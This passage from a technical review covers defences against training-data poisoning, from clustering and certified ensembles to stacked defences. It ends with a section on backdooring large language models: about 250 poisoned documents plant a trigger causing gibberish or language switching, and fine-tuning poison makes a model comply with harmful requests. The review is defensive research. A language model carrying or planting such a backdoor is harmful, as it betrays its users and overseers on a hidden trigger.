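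Unusual clean images fare slightly better than under a filter, because the cat photographed from above is still used to train a tenth of the models. But if the weights depend on how many neighbours a sample has, tightly grouped poison of the kind Koh and colleagues built would get a higher weight than ordinary images.

A newer design from Khalifa University and the University of Milan scores each data point's susceptibility to attack. It uses the score, rather than random assignment, to decide which of several smaller voting models trains on that point. If the scores are accurate, the defender could keep risky samples away from most of the models.

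### Groups that do not help one another

*Incompatibility Clustering as a Defense Against Backdoor Poisoning Attacks* (Jin, Sun and Rinard, 2021) splits the data by its effect on training instead of its appearance. The method is based on the observation that training on poisoned images should not improve a model's accuracy on clean ones, or vice versa.

To make this precise, they train a model on a random fraction of a set S, for example half, and measure its average error on the whole of S. Call this ε(S). They then train on a random fraction of S and another set T together, and again measure the error on S, which gives ε(S|T). T is incompatible with S if

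ε(S) ≤ ε(S|T)

so adding T does not help the model with S. Jin and colleagues proved that if every part of the clean data is incompatible with every part of the poisoned data, and vice versa, the smallest subset with the lowest possible ε(S) is either entirely clean or entirely poisoned. Finding that subset exactly would mean comparing far too many candidates, so they approximate it:

1. Train a model on a random part of the dataset.
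2. Compute the loss on every sample and select those with the lowest loss.
3. Continue training on a random part of the selection, then select again, and keep shrinking the selection until it reaches a set size.
4. Put the selected samples aside as one group, and repeat the search on what is left until every sample belongs to a group.
5. Train a new model on each group. Each model votes for every group in which it classifies more than half the samples correctly, and its vote counts as many times as there are samples in its own group.
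6. Keep the groups that receive more than half of all possible votes.

Suppose the method divides 50,000 images into three clean groups of 20,000, 15,000 and 14,500 and a poisoned group of 500. The models trained on clean groups correctly classify one another's images, so each clean group receives at least 49,500 of the 50,000 votes. The poisoned group receives only its own 500 votes and is discarded. An attacker gains nothing by splitting the poison into many small groups, because each group has only as many votes as it has images. The method needs a clean majority and groups that don't mix clean and poisoned images, since a mostly clean group would pass the vote and its poisoned images would be kept.

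Jin and colleagues tested their method in 165 backdoor scenarios on CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs, usually with 5%, 10% or 20% of one class poisoned. It reduced the attack success rate to below 1%, their threshold for a successful defence, in 134 scenarios. It succeeded in 50 of 55 scenarios at the lowest poisoning level, but in only 36 of 55 at the highest. The hardest triggers were 8 × 8 pixel pictures on CIFAR-10, such as a copyright sign, against which it succeeded in 12 of 24 scenarios. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was about 91%, compared with 93% after training on clean data.

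The method succeeded in 22 of 24 scenarios against small patches moved from one class to another. The best of three older filters, which included spectral signatures and activation clustering, succeeded in five. The difference may be smaller in practice, because under the 1% cut-off a filter that reduces an attack's success rate to 2% counts as a failure.

The experiments also supported the method's assumption, as adding poison lowered accuracy on clean training images in every poisoned CIFAR-10 dataset that Jin and colleagues examined. The assumption is less likely to hold for targeted clean-label attacks. A slightly altered picture of a dog, labelled "dog", is still a useful training example, so the method would probably group it with the clean images.

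### Correcting labels before adversarial training

Adversarial training doesn't check labels, so it seems sensible to correct them first. *A Behaviour-Informed Approach to Mitigate Data Poisoning Attacks for Machine Learning* (Paracha, 2025) presents SecureLearn, a method that does this. It is meant mainly for older models, such as decision trees, random forests and naive Bayes classifiers (which estimate the probability of each feature separately).

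Random forests and support vector machines do not learn by following a gradient, so ordinary adversarial training does not suit them. Paracha tried adversarial training on images of skin lesions and then poisoned 10% of the training data. A random forest's accuracy fell from 80% to 58% and a support vector machine's from 75% to 36%, while a small neural network's fell by only two percentage points.

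SecureLearn has four steps:

1. Find each sample's seven nearest neighbours and give the sample their most common label if at least 40% of them have it.
2. Delete samples that lie more than three standard deviations from the mean.
3. Train a preliminary model and compute how important each feature is to its predictions.
4. Add slightly perturbed copies of the samples near the class boundaries, and train the final model on the enlarged dataset.

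The relabelling rule is loose. Three of seven neighbours are enough to reach the 40% threshold, so the rule relabels a correctly labelled cat as a dog if its neighbours are three dogs, two cats and two ships.

The perturbation is also much simpler than in ordinary adversarial training:

change to a feature = 0.01 · sign(f · x + 0.001)

Here f is the feature's importance and x is its value. If pixel values start at 0 and the importance scores are non-negative, as they usually are, the formula adds 0.01 to every pixel, whatever its importance. It does not search for the change that most increases the loss, so this step is closer to training on slightly brightened copies than to training on a worst case.

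Paracha tested SecureLearn on measurements of 150 iris flowers and on two collections of handwritten digits, with 10–20% of the data poisoned. One attack flipped labels at random, and another added a relabelled copy of a group of samples. The third, from *Outlier-Oriented Poisoning Attack* (Paracha, Arshad and colleagues, 2024), relabelled the samples farthest from the class boundaries. Such samples usually have correctly labelled neighbours of their own class, so nearest-neighbour relabelling should handle them well. None of the three attacks was tailored to the defence.

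Recall, the share of each class's samples that the model recognises, was at least 97% for neural networks but fell to 84% for random forests, 78% for decision trees and 57% for naive Bayes on MNIST.

The thesis also reports accuracy above 90% throughout, which is hard to reconcile with a recall of 57%. The ten digits are about equally common in MNIST, so average recall and ordinary accuracy should be nearly equal. A possible explanation is that the reported accuracy is an average over ten yes-or-no questions, one for each digit. Each misclassified image then counts as an error for two of the ten digits, and a recall of 57% corresponds to an accuracy of 1 − 2 × 0.43/10, or 91%. Random guessing would score 82% on this measure, so recall is more informative.

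### BagFlip: certificates from noise

The vote-gap certificate covers changes to the training data but not a trigger in the test image. *BagFlip* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2022) covers both by combining bagging with random noise. It draws a small random subsample of the training data for each of 1,000 models, then randomly changes some of the feature values. If the attacker might alter labels, it randomly changes some of those too. It adds the same kind of noise to the test input before each model votes.

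Noise can limit the effect of a trigger. Suppose, for example, that there are two classes, the images are black and white, and the noise leaves each pixel unchanged with probability 0.8. The trigger turns one white pixel of the test image black. After the noise, that pixel is white in 80% of the copies of the clean image and 20% of the copies of the triggered one. In both cases, the models therefore receive copies with that pixel white and copies with it black, but in different proportions.

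Let p be the winning class's share of the votes on the clean image. In the worst case, the winner gets every vote on the copies with a white pixel, which the trigger makes rarer, and only the remaining p − 0.8 on the copies with a black one, which become four times as common. Its share on the triggered image is then

0.2 + 4 · (p − 0.8)

This is more than half if p is above 87.5%. For a two-pixel trigger, p must be above about 97%, so larger triggers soon become impossible to certify.

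Now suppose the attacker has also altered 0.1% of the training data, and each model trains on 100 draws. The chance that a subsample contains no altered sample is 0.999^100, or 90.5%. The noise and the draws are independent, so their probabilities multiply. A clean subsample and a white pixel occur together with a probability of 0.905 × 0.8 = 0.724 before the trigger is added and 0.905 × 0.2 = 0.181 afterwards. If we give up all the votes from the other 9.5% of subsamples, the winner's guaranteed share is

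0.181 + 4 · (p − 0.095 − 0.724)

and p has to be about 90%. The bound that Zhang and colleagues compute is tighter, because the noise also hides part of the attacker's changes to the training samples. A model that draws an altered sample is therefore not a complete loss.

With a one-pixel trigger and 1.5% of the training data poisoned, BagFlip certified 96.5% of test images of handwritten 0s and 1s, while an earlier method certified none. On a two-class version of CIFAR-10, BagFlip certified at most 41% even without poisoned training data, and 29% with 0.2% poisoned. On the full CIFAR-10 and on EMBER, a dataset for detecting malware, the backdoor certificates were almost useless because the models could not learn from such noisy data.

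The noise is also a disadvantage when the attacker can change a training image arbitrarily and uses no trigger. With 0.53% of MNIST poisoned this way, plain bagging certified 61% of the test images, while BagFlip certified 57% or 39%, depending on the amount of noise.

### PECAN: certificates from two proofs

*PECAN* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2023) replaces the noise with a proof for each model. It divides the training data with a hash, as in a partition ensemble, and trains one model on each part. For each model and test input, existing verification software then tries to prove that no permitted change to the input can alter the model's answer. If the proof fails, the model abstains.

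Let n_A be the number of proven votes for the winning class, n_B the number for the runner-up and n_0 the number of abstentions. The prediction is safe from any permitted trigger combined with up to

ρ = ⌊(n_A − n_B − n_0 − t) / 2⌋

insertions or deletions in the training data, where t is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise.

In the earlier example, 250 models cast 150 votes for "cat", 60 for "dog" and 40 for other classes. Without a trigger, the prediction survives 45 changes to the training data if ties go to "cat". If the software can prove that a trigger cannot change any votes except 20 of those for "cat", the worst case is that a trigger switches those 20 to "dog", which leaves 130 against 80. With a gap of 50, the prediction survives 25 changes to the training data. In PECAN, triggers and poison therefore reduce the same vote gap, and their effects add up.

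The proofs also help when a model has already learned a backdoor. If a model classifies a stop sign as a speed-limit sign only because of a sticker, removing the sticker changes its output. When the permitted changes are large enough to cover the sticker, no valid proof exists and the model abstains, whereas a plain partition ensemble would count its vote.

Zhang and colleagues tested PECAN on EMBER, which has 600,000 training samples. The attacker altered 0.1% of them so that a trigger of three feature values would make malware look harmless. PECAN used 3,000 models, each trained on about 200 samples using a method that makes proofs easier. The table compares PECAN with its two components and two outlier filters.

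| Defence | Malware with trigger accepted | Malware with trigger detected | No answer | Accuracy on clean test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.2% | 32.8% | – | 98.4% |
| Spectral signatures | 67.1% | 32.9% | – | 98.1% |
| Isolation Forest, a filter on raw features | 28.7% | 71.3% | – | 94.2% |
| Partition vote alone | 33.9% | 41.9% | 24.2% | 79.1% |
| Robust training and proofs, one model | 6.6% | 28.9% | 64.5% | 62.0% |
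| PECAN | 2.2% | 29.5% | 68.4% | 42.4% |
| PECAN, always answering | 25.5% | 74.5% | – | 89.2% |

PECAN let through less malware than either component alone, which is direct evidence that combining them helps. This was largely because it often gave no answer, including for 56% of the clean test data, compared with 32% for the single robust model. When Zhang and colleagues made it answer every time, it accepted 25.5% of the malware, only slightly less than Isolation Forest did, and its clean accuracy was five points lower. PECAN is therefore most useful where someone can examine the unanswered cases.

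The benefit was smaller on images. When 0.2% of a two-class CIFAR-10 dataset was poisoned, a partition vote reduced the attack success rate from 95.5% to 6.2%, and PECAN reduced it to 0.9% but gave no answer for 77% of the triggered images. On MNIST, the two methods gave identical results because the setting that worked best for PECAN's proofs turned it into an ordinary partition vote.

Stronger proofs are available but slow. For 100 medium-sized networks, one such method took 42 minutes to check a single small photograph.

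Zhang and colleagues suggest using PECAN alongside a filter. An attacker has to add more poison to get past the certificate, which should make the poison easier for a filter to detect. This is a good argument for combining them, provided the certificate remains valid with the filter added.

### Why the order of the steps matters

The certificate of Levine and Feizi requires that inserting or deleting one training sample changes at most one model. It does not matter how a model comes out of its part of the data, as long as the same part always produces the same model. The same holds for PECAN. The procedure for each part may therefore include a filter, adversarial training or both:

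model = train(filter(part))

A poisoned image can mislead the filter in its own part, but it has no influence on the other parts.

If the filter runs on the whole dataset first, one inserted image can change which other images it deletes. Suppose a defender applies spectral signatures to all 50,000 images of the running example, deletes the 750 highest-scoring images from each class, and then divides the rest among 250 models. Inserting one more ship slightly changes the variance of the ships' representations in every direction. If two directions have almost the same variance, the main direction can switch from one to the other, and the filter may then delete 750 entirely different ships.

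In that case, 750 images return to the training data and 750 others leave it. These 1,500 changes average six per part, so one inserted image changes the training data of nearly every model. Most insertions would not have this effect, but a certificate has to hold for the worst one, so the prediction that was safe from 45 insertions is no longer certified against even one.

The loss is smaller if the defender can prove that one insertion changes the filter's decision on at most s other images. Each insertion then affects at most s + 1 parts, and the certificate shrinks to

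⌊ρ / (s + 1)⌋

With s = 5, the 45 insertions become 7. Such a limit is hard to prove for any filter that uses a network trained on the suspect data, because one image can change the network's weights and therefore the representation of every other image.

A filter can safely run first if it applies a fixed rule to each sample separately, as a sphere filter does when its centroids and cut-offs come from a trusted set. An inserted image then cannot affect the decision on any other image, so s = 0 and the certificate still holds. SAGE also meets this condition if the attacker cannot influence its verified images or the separate image collection used to train its network.

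The other combinations do not meet this condition. In weighted bagging, one new sample can change the outlier scores, and therefore the weights, of many others. Incompatibility clustering forms its groups by training on the whole dataset. In SecureLearn, one sample can be among the nearest neighbours of many others and change the result of the vote on all their labels.

Micro-model voting comes closer. With 100 equally weighted models, poisoning one slice of the training data changes each packet's score by at most 0.01, so packets whose scores are further than that from the threshold are classified as before. But any number of packets may have scores within 0.01 of the threshold, and the final detector is a single model trained on all the packets that remain after the vote.

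The certificate holds if each model trains adversarially on its own part of the dataset, because the inner loop of ordinary adversarial training uses only the current model and that model's own training images. The defender loses this guarantee by first computing perturbed images with a network trained on the whole dataset and then dividing them among the models.

Keeping every step inside the parts makes outliers harder to detect. With 250 parts, each model has 200 images. If all 500 poisoned images carry the label "ship", an average part contains about 20 real ships and two poisoned images with that label. The poisoned share is the same as in the full dataset, but 22 images are far too few to show how representations normally vary when each consists of 4,096 numbers, as in Hayase and colleagues' experiments. The representations are also poor, because a network trained on 200 images classifies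 only about a third of images correctly.

The poison is also spread unevenly. By chance, about 34 of the 250 parts would contain no poisoned images and about 13 would contain five or more. A filter that deletes three "ships" from each part would remove only real ships from the 34 clean parts and leave at least two poisoned images in each of the 13 most poisoned.

The lack of data also harms adversarial training, which lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by more than nine points even with all 50,000 images. The loss would presumably be much larger with only 200. Splitting the data into 50 parts of 1,000 images helps both the filter and the training, but even a unanimous vote of the 50 models is certified against at most 25 changes.

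Filtering inside the parts doesn't directly raise the certified number, because the proof treats every part the attacker has touched as compromised, even if the filter would have deleted the poison there. The number rises only if filtering makes the models agree more often, and it can fall if the filter deletes too many clean images. Filtering would mainly help against attacks too large for the certificate, such as the 500-image attack here.

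A defender can reduce this drawback by computing representations with a network pretrained on data the attacker cannot reach. All 250 filters can then use the same good representations without poison spreading from one part to another.

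## What happens when existing defences are stacked

A defender who does not want a purpose-built method such as PECAN can run an existing filter, adversarial training method and voting scheme one after another. Kure, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) recommend all three in *Detecting and Preventing Data Poisoning Attacks on AI Models*. According to their abstract, anomaly detection and adversarial training restored accuracy "by an average of 15-20%", and ensembles added another layer of protection. A measured gain of that size would be the most direct evidence for combining the three defences.

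### A recovery with no defended model

Kure and colleagues ran two experiments. In the first, they trained ResNet50, an image network, on CIFAR-10. They poisoned the cat and dog classes by swapping 500 images between them and changing 5% of the labels, which reduced accuracy from 92.3% to 65.1%. In the second, they trained a random forest to detect fraud in a dataset of one million insurance claims. Flipping 5% of the fraud labels reduced accuracy from 97.2% to 74.5%.

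All these figures come from undefended models, and the paper's results compare only clean models with poisoned ones. The random forest is itself an ensemble, but here it is the model under attack. The paper describes no algorithm for a filter, adversarial training or an ensemble defence, and it gives no cut-off, perturbation limit or number of voting models. The meaning of "15-20%" is also unclear. For the image network, it could mean a recovery to 80–85% accuracy if Kure and colleagues counted percentage points, 75–78% if they meant a relative increase, or about 70% if they meant a share of the lost accuracy.

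The reported losses are also hard to reconcile with one another. Cats and dogs make up 2,000 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Kure and colleagues report an F1 score for each class, which combines recall with precision (the share of the model's answers for that class that are right). The average F1 score for cats and dogs fell from 0.90 to about 0.57. If recall was similar to the F1 score, the clean model classified about 1,800 of these images correctly. Misclassifying all of them would lower overall accuracy by 18 percentage points, less than the reported 27.

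Kure and colleagues say that they poisoned cats and dogs, but judging by the F1 scores, those two classes account for only about 7 of the 27 points lost. The other eight classes must then have lost about 25 points each. The researchers also mention relabelling a third class, apparently trucks, but that would not explain such large losses across all eight.

The fraud results contain a clearer contradiction. Let π be the share of claims that are fraudulent, r the recall and f the false positive rate, which is the share of honest claims that the model flags. Then

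precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

For the poisoned model, Kure and colleagues report a precision of 0.38, a recall of 0.47 and a false positive rate of 2.8%. These figures are consistent only if about 3.5% of the claims are fraudulent, or 35 in every 1,000. The model would then miss about 18 or 19 of those 35 and wrongly flag 27 honest claims, so its accuracy would be about 95% rather than the reported 74.5%. For the accuracy to be 74.5% with the same recall and false positive rate, about 45% of the claims would have to be fraudulent, but then the precision would be 0.93, not 0.38.

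The clean model's figures are also inconsistent. They imply that 2.1% of claims are fraudulent and that the model's accuracy is 99%, not the reported 97.2%. The share of fraud should be the same for both models if they were tested on the same data. However, Kure and colleagues describe poisoning the data before splitting it into training and test sets, so some of the test labels may have been wrong too.

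The size of the attack is also uncertain. Kure and colleagues flip 5% of the fraud labels in one passage and 5% of the labels in both classes in another. If 3.5% of a million claims are fraudulent, flipping only fraud labels changes 1,750 labels, or less than 0.2% of the dataset. Flipping both kinds also labels about 48,000 honest claims as fraud, outnumbering the roughly 33,000 fraudulent claims still labelled correctly. The larger attack could do serious damage, but the paper contains no measurement of a defence against it.

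### Rules for predicting conflicts

Duddu, Zhang and Asokan (2024), in *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts*, considered more than data poisoning. A company may also want the same model to resist altered inputs and theft, protect private data, and treat groups of people fairly. Testing every combination of defences takes a lot of work, so they looked for rules for predicting, from the design of two defences, whether one will undermine the other.

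Choosing defences that act at different stages, a common rule of thumb, does not always prevent conflicts between them. For example, a model's owner can plant a harmless backdoor as a watermark, to prove later that somebody has copied the model. Adversarial training can suppress that backdoor, even though the owner planted it at an earlier stage.

Duddu and colleagues call their method Def\Con. It asks up to four questions about two defences, in the order in which the defender applies them:

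1. Do both defences act at the same stage, meaning before, during or after training? If not, skip to question 3.
2. Does the later defence change the whole dataset or the whole model? If it does, it overrides the earlier one and the two conflict. If it changes only some samples or predictions, or nothing at all, they don't.
3. Does the earlier defence rely on a weakness, as a watermark can rely on a backdoor? If not, there is no conflict.
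4. Does the later defence remove that weakness? If it does, the two conflict.

Def\Con correctly predicted the results for seven of eight combinations that other researchers had already tested. Duddu and colleagues then tested 30 new combinations on small pictures of clothing (FMNIST) and photographs of faces (UTKFace). They counted a combination as a conflict if either defence worked worse than it did alone on at least one dataset. Def\Con's predictions were correct for 27 of the 30.

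That sounds better than it is, because 22 of the 30 combinations worked. Always predicting "no conflict" would have been right 22 times. Duddu and colleagues therefore use balanced accuracy, which averages the share of working combinations and the share of conflicts that a method identifies:

(22/22 + 5/8) / 2 = 81%

Def\Con's balanced accuracy was 90% on the eight older combinations. The rule of thumb about different stages reached only 36% on the new combinations and 40% on the older ones. When Duddu and colleagues changed the defences' settings, one conflict that Def\Con had missed disappeared, which raised Def\Con's balanced accuracy on the new combinations to 86%.

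All eight conflicts that Def\Con predicted correctly, three among the older combinations and five among the new ones, involved a watermark, so there is little evidence that it can predict other kinds. It also missed the only new conflict between adversarial training and a defence against poisoning. In that test, the attacker put a white patch on 10% of the training images. The defender trained adversarially and then pruned the network by deleting the parameters that seemed to serve the backdoor.

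| Dataset | Measure | No defence | Adversarial training | Pruning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMNIST | Clean accuracy | 91.0% | 86.9% | 86.5% | 90.4% |
| FMNIST | Accuracy on adversarially altered test images | 8.0% | 76.6% | not reported | 46.0% |
| FMNIST | Backdoor success | 99.9% | not reported | 66.4% | 79.7% |
| UTKFace | Clean accuracy | 80.3% | 73.4% | 65.4% | 80.3% |
| UTKFace | Accuracy on adversarially altered test images | 0.0% | 37.4% | not reported | 0.0% |
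| UTKFace | Backdoor success | 100.0% | not reported | 8.6% | 0.0% |

On the face data, pruning stopped the backdoor but removed all the benefit of adversarial training. Clean accuracy returned to the level of an undefended network, which also suggests that pruning undid the adversarial training. On the clothing data, the combination did worse than each defence alone at the task that defence was designed for, although backdoor success varied so much between runs that the difference between 66% and 80% may be due to chance.

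Duddu and colleagues suspect that adversarial training uses some of the same parameters that store the poison. They tried four strengths of adversarial training and a range of pruning thresholds, but no setting removed the conflict. They did not report how often the backdoor worked after adversarial training alone, so their test can't show whether that training had strengthened it.

Def\Con would presumably classify a filter and later adversarial training as compatible, since the two act at different stages and a filter does not rely on a weakness in the model. Duddu and colleagues tested neither this combination nor a partition ensemble. They left out filters because earlier work, including Koh and colleagues', had shown that attackers could evade them.

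Two known problems with stacking the three defences fall outside the four questions. Filtering the whole dataset before partitioning it can invalidate an ensemble's certificate, even if both defences still work in practice. A defence can also increase the risk that another is meant to reduce; adversarial training, for example, can increase the risk from backdoors. Duddu and colleagues considered rejecting every combination with this second problem, but decided against it because the rule would also discard several that work.

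### More than 700 combinations

In *Landseer*, Sharma, Torres-Arias and colleagues (2026) built software that tests combinations of defences instead of predicting the outcome. It runs each defence in its own container with the software it needs, then passes the resulting data or model to the next defence.

Sharma and colleagues considered 35 published defences, but 11 had no public code, four were for tabular data, and six had faults they could not repair. They eventually used 11, which gave more than 700 combinations, and tested these on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-20, a small image network. The software compares each combination with the same combination minus one defence. It counts only changes of at least 2% and classes those of more than 5% as severe.

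Removing outliers before adversarial training improved the scores of both defences by more than 5%. Removing backdoors after adversarial training caused a conflict, as it had for Duddu and colleagues. Sharma and colleagues used a different pruning method and dataset, so the conflict does not seem to depend on one algorithm.

A plausible reason why the order matters is that a filter changes only the data, before adversarial training begins, whereas pruning deletes parts of the network that adversarial training has just adjusted. Filtering first also lets the defender compute representations with an ordinarily trained network. This helps because, in Weng and colleagues' experiments, spectral signatures did no better than chance on adversarially trained networks.

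Def\Con judges larger combinations of defences by their pairs, and *Landseer* also gives a reason to be cautious about this. When Sharma and colleagues used only outlier removal and watermarking, their order made no difference. Once they added adversarial training or backdoor removal, removing the outliers first worked better. Duddu and colleagues tested a few combinations of three defences, but none included both adversarial training and a defence against poisoning.

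### What the improved scores measure

The score for adversarial training in *Landseer* is the share of adversarially altered test images that the model classifies correctly. This measures protection against an attacker who manipulates the inputs to a finished model, so the gains in *Landseer* are not evidence that the combination resists poisoning. The adversarially trained networks of Weng and colleagues were an improvement by this measure, but they were also more vulnerable to a backdoor.

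The score for outlier removal is the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen outlier gets a higher outlier score than a randomly chosen normal sample. Guessing gives 0.5. The score measures how well the filter ranks samples, but not whether the few poisoned samples it misses are enough for an attack. Sharma and colleagues list attack success among their measures, but do not report it for outlier removal combined with adversarial training. They also do not name an attack or a poisoning rate for that test.

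The two defences may not have helped each other. The filter finishes before adversarial training begins, so the training cannot improve the filter's ranking of the samples. The rise in that score may simply come from a comparison with a pipeline that had no filter. Adversarial training should also improve accuracy on altered images in almost any pipeline. Showing that the filter contributed to this accuracy would require figures for adversarial training with and without the filter, but Sharma and colleagues report only the direction and rough size of each change.

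Another result from Sharma and colleagues raises doubts about the 5% threshold. When they added a fingerprinting tool or an explanation tool to a combination of five defences, accuracy on altered images rose by more than 5%. Fingerprinting tools check whether somebody has copied a model, and explanation tools estimate which parts of an input influenced its answer. Duddu and colleagues classify both as making no change to the data or the model, so it is unclear how they could make the model more robust. Random variation between training runs could account for the increase, but Sharma and colleagues do not report how much their results varied.

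### What official guidance recommends

Public bodies recommend each of the three techniques, but they claim less for them than Kure and colleagues do. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, lists adversarial training in its taxonomy of attacks and countermeasures as a defence against altered inputs, and warns of its drawbacks.

For availability attacks, NIST recommends cleaning the training data and describes robust training as "an alternative approach". Its examples of robust training include voting among several models, loss functions that ignore the worst-fitting samples, and adding random noise during training. NIST therefore presents filters and ensembles as alternatives rather than as layers to combine. It doesn't list adversarial training as a countermeasure to availability attacks, although the evidence for adversarial training is strongest against these attacks, at least when the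 attacker makes only small changes to the images.

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. ATLAS lists poisoned training data as one way for an attacker to keep a foothold in a system, and has separate entries for all three kinds of countermeasure, which the independent website PromptRiskDB reproduces. The entry on hardening models recommends adversarial training against "adversarial inputs", and the entry on ensembles recommends using several models at prediction time to increase robustness. Only the third entry, *Sanitize Training Data*, is explicitly about removing or repairing poisoned samples. It advises doing this before training, and repeatedly if the model keeps learning from new data.

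These entries cover all three techniques, but each describes only one, so none of them is evidence that the techniques work better together.

Official advice on layering defences tends to cover the whole life of a system. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) advises organisations to plan protection from the start, to analyse, clean and protect the data they collect, to train on data from reliable sources, and to test the finished model thoroughly. These measures are less likely to interfere with one another than three changes to the same training process. Checking where a dataset came from, for instance, does not alter how a network learns from it.

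The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) asserts that in all settings effective defence "combines anomaly detection, robust optimization, and trust-aware data filtering", but it cites no experiment with such a combination to support this claim. It also acknowledges that most defences applied during training remain largely ineffective against clean-label attacks and stealthy backdoors.

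### Testing with and without each layer

Researchers can measure what each defence contributes with an ablation, removing one part of the system at a time and repeating the test. No published study appears to have done this for a combination of an outlier filter, adversarial training and a partition ensemble under the same poisoning attack. The PECAN paper compares the full defence with its components, but PECAN has no outlier filter.

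*RAGuard* (2026) provides a good example of an ablation on a neighbouring problem. It protects language models against false documents planted in the collection they search, while their training data stay clean. One of its two layers trains the retriever, which finds and ranks documents, on adversarial examples. The other measures how much removing a document would change the answer and the model's uncertainty about it, and treats documents with an unusually large effect as suspicious.

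With only the retriever training, 7.2% of attacks still succeeded, while the document check alone stopped them all. Adding the retriever training to the document check could not reduce attacks further, but it was still worth having because it improved the ranking of documents, raising the two reported quality scores from 0.259 and 0.176 to 0.314 and 0.215. A single figure for the complete system would not have shown that the document check was enough to stop the attacks in this test.

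*SHIELD-IDS* (2026) comes closer to combining the three defences in its structure. It describes a defence for software that detects network intrusions. An outlier filter screens each incoming sample, a smoothing step removes small disturbances, and several different models vote on the result. On one dataset, accuracy was 17.4 percentage points higher than that of an undefended neural network. But the attacks altered the inputs to trained models, not the training data, and the paper leaves adversarial training and adaptive attacks to future work.

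Research on poisoned intrusion detectors is less advanced. *Robustness Analysis of Machine Learning Models for IoT Intrusion Detection* (2026) retrained four kinds of model on poisoned data to measure the damage. Its findings are meant to inform a defence that combines adversarial training, anomaly filtering and checks on individual features. Kure and colleagues cite a 2024 framework by Keshavarzkalhori and others that combines data cleaning, robust training and continuous monitoring. They report that it reduced the success rate of poisoning attacks by up to 85%, but that its performance against adaptive attackers is unknown.

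*SHIELD-IDS* also makes the usual argument for layers, that an attacker has to get past all of them independently. If three layers each stop 90% of attacks and their failures are unrelated, only 0.1% of attacks get through. But if the same attacks defeat all three, 10% get through, and the second and third layers add nothing. An adaptive attacker looks for attacks that defeat every layer. NIST cites research that defeated 13 published defences against altered inputs with attacks designed for each defence, and it supports testing new defences this way.

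Even the figure of 10% assumes that no layer makes another one's task harder. The sticker experiments of Weng and colleagues suggest that adversarial training can do so. Suppose 5% of CIFAR-10 is poisoned and a filter removes four fifths of the poison, leaving about 1%. In those experiments, the backdoor at that rate succeeded in 15% of attempts after ordinary training and in 89% after adversarial training. If the remaining poison behaves like the poison in those tests, the filter alone protects the model fairly well, and adding adversarial training removes most of that protection.

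A full ablation would need eight versions of the system: one with no defence, three with a single defence, three with a pair and one with all three. The attacker would have to know which version they faced, and the researchers would have to report both attack success and clean accuracy for each. Computing time does not seem to be the obstacle, at least on CIFAR-10. A targeted attack with 100 attempts per version requires training 800 systems. Adversarial training, used in half of them, takes about six times as long as ordinary training, and the filter, also used in half, needs an extra training run. If an ordinary run takes 15 minutes, as a short undefended run did for Yang and colleagues, the total is about 800 hours, or roughly a month on one graphics card, not counting the work of designing the adaptive attacks.

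## Poisoned training data in large language models

The attacks described so far typically poison about 1% of the training data or more. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a large language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) from hundreds of billions of tokens of text, much of it from the web. Developers then fine-tune the model on a far smaller collection of instructions and preferred answers. One per cent of the pretraining text would be millions of documents, more than most attackers could plant. If an attack's success depended on the poisoning rate, larger models would be safer, because they train on more text and the same number of poisoned documents would be a smaller share of it.

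### 250 documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether this is true. The study was a collaboration between the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The researchers trained models of four sizes from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each model received about 20 tokens per parameter, a common estimate of the best balance between model size and data, so the largest trained on 260 billion tokens. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training text. They also trained the two smaller models on half and twice the usual amount of data, and repeated every set-up three times, for a total of 72 models.

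The backdoor made a model produce gibberish whenever the word "SUDO" appeared in angle brackets. Each poisoned document began like an ordinary text, continued with this trigger and ended in several hundred random tokens. Researchers can measure such a backdoor right after pretraining, whereas many others show only after fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues measured it using perplexity, which is high when a text is improbable. When perplexity rose by 50 after the trigger, the text was already visibly damaged.

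At every model size, the attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but 250 raised perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, so the attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the training data.

The pattern held for a different backdoor, which made an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters switch from English to German. It also held when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the number of poisoned examples needed. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) reports a threshold of about 50 poisoned examples for a similar fine-tuning backdoor, in datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples and models with one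 to eight billion parameters.

Adding more clean text may do little to weaken what the model has learned about the trigger, because clean text never contains it. Larger models also learn from fewer examples, which may offset any remaining dilution.

General damage to a model follows a different rule. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much poison raises perplexity on ordinary text, relative to a clean model. The increase was roughly

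Δ ≈ C · εᵃ

where ε is the poisoned share of the tokens, and C and a depend on the model's size and on how long it has trained. If a were 1.5, ten times as much clean text would cut the damage to about 3% of what it had been. An attacker who wants to make a model worse in general must keep pace with the growth of the data, while one who wants a simple backdoor apparently need not.

### How far the result extends

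In tests by Souly and colleagues, backdoors planted during pretraining did not survive later fine-tuning. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for still larger models or for more harmful behaviour, such as writing insecure code. It also argues that an attacker's main difficulty is getting chosen text into a training set, since someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer.

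An attack's success also depends on which poisoned examples the attacker uses, not only how many. In *Pick Your Poison* (2026), the success rate of fine-tuning backdoors ranged from 3% to 80% with the same number of poisoned examples, depending on which ones the attacker picked from a common pool. A defender who tests only random selections could badly underestimate the danger.

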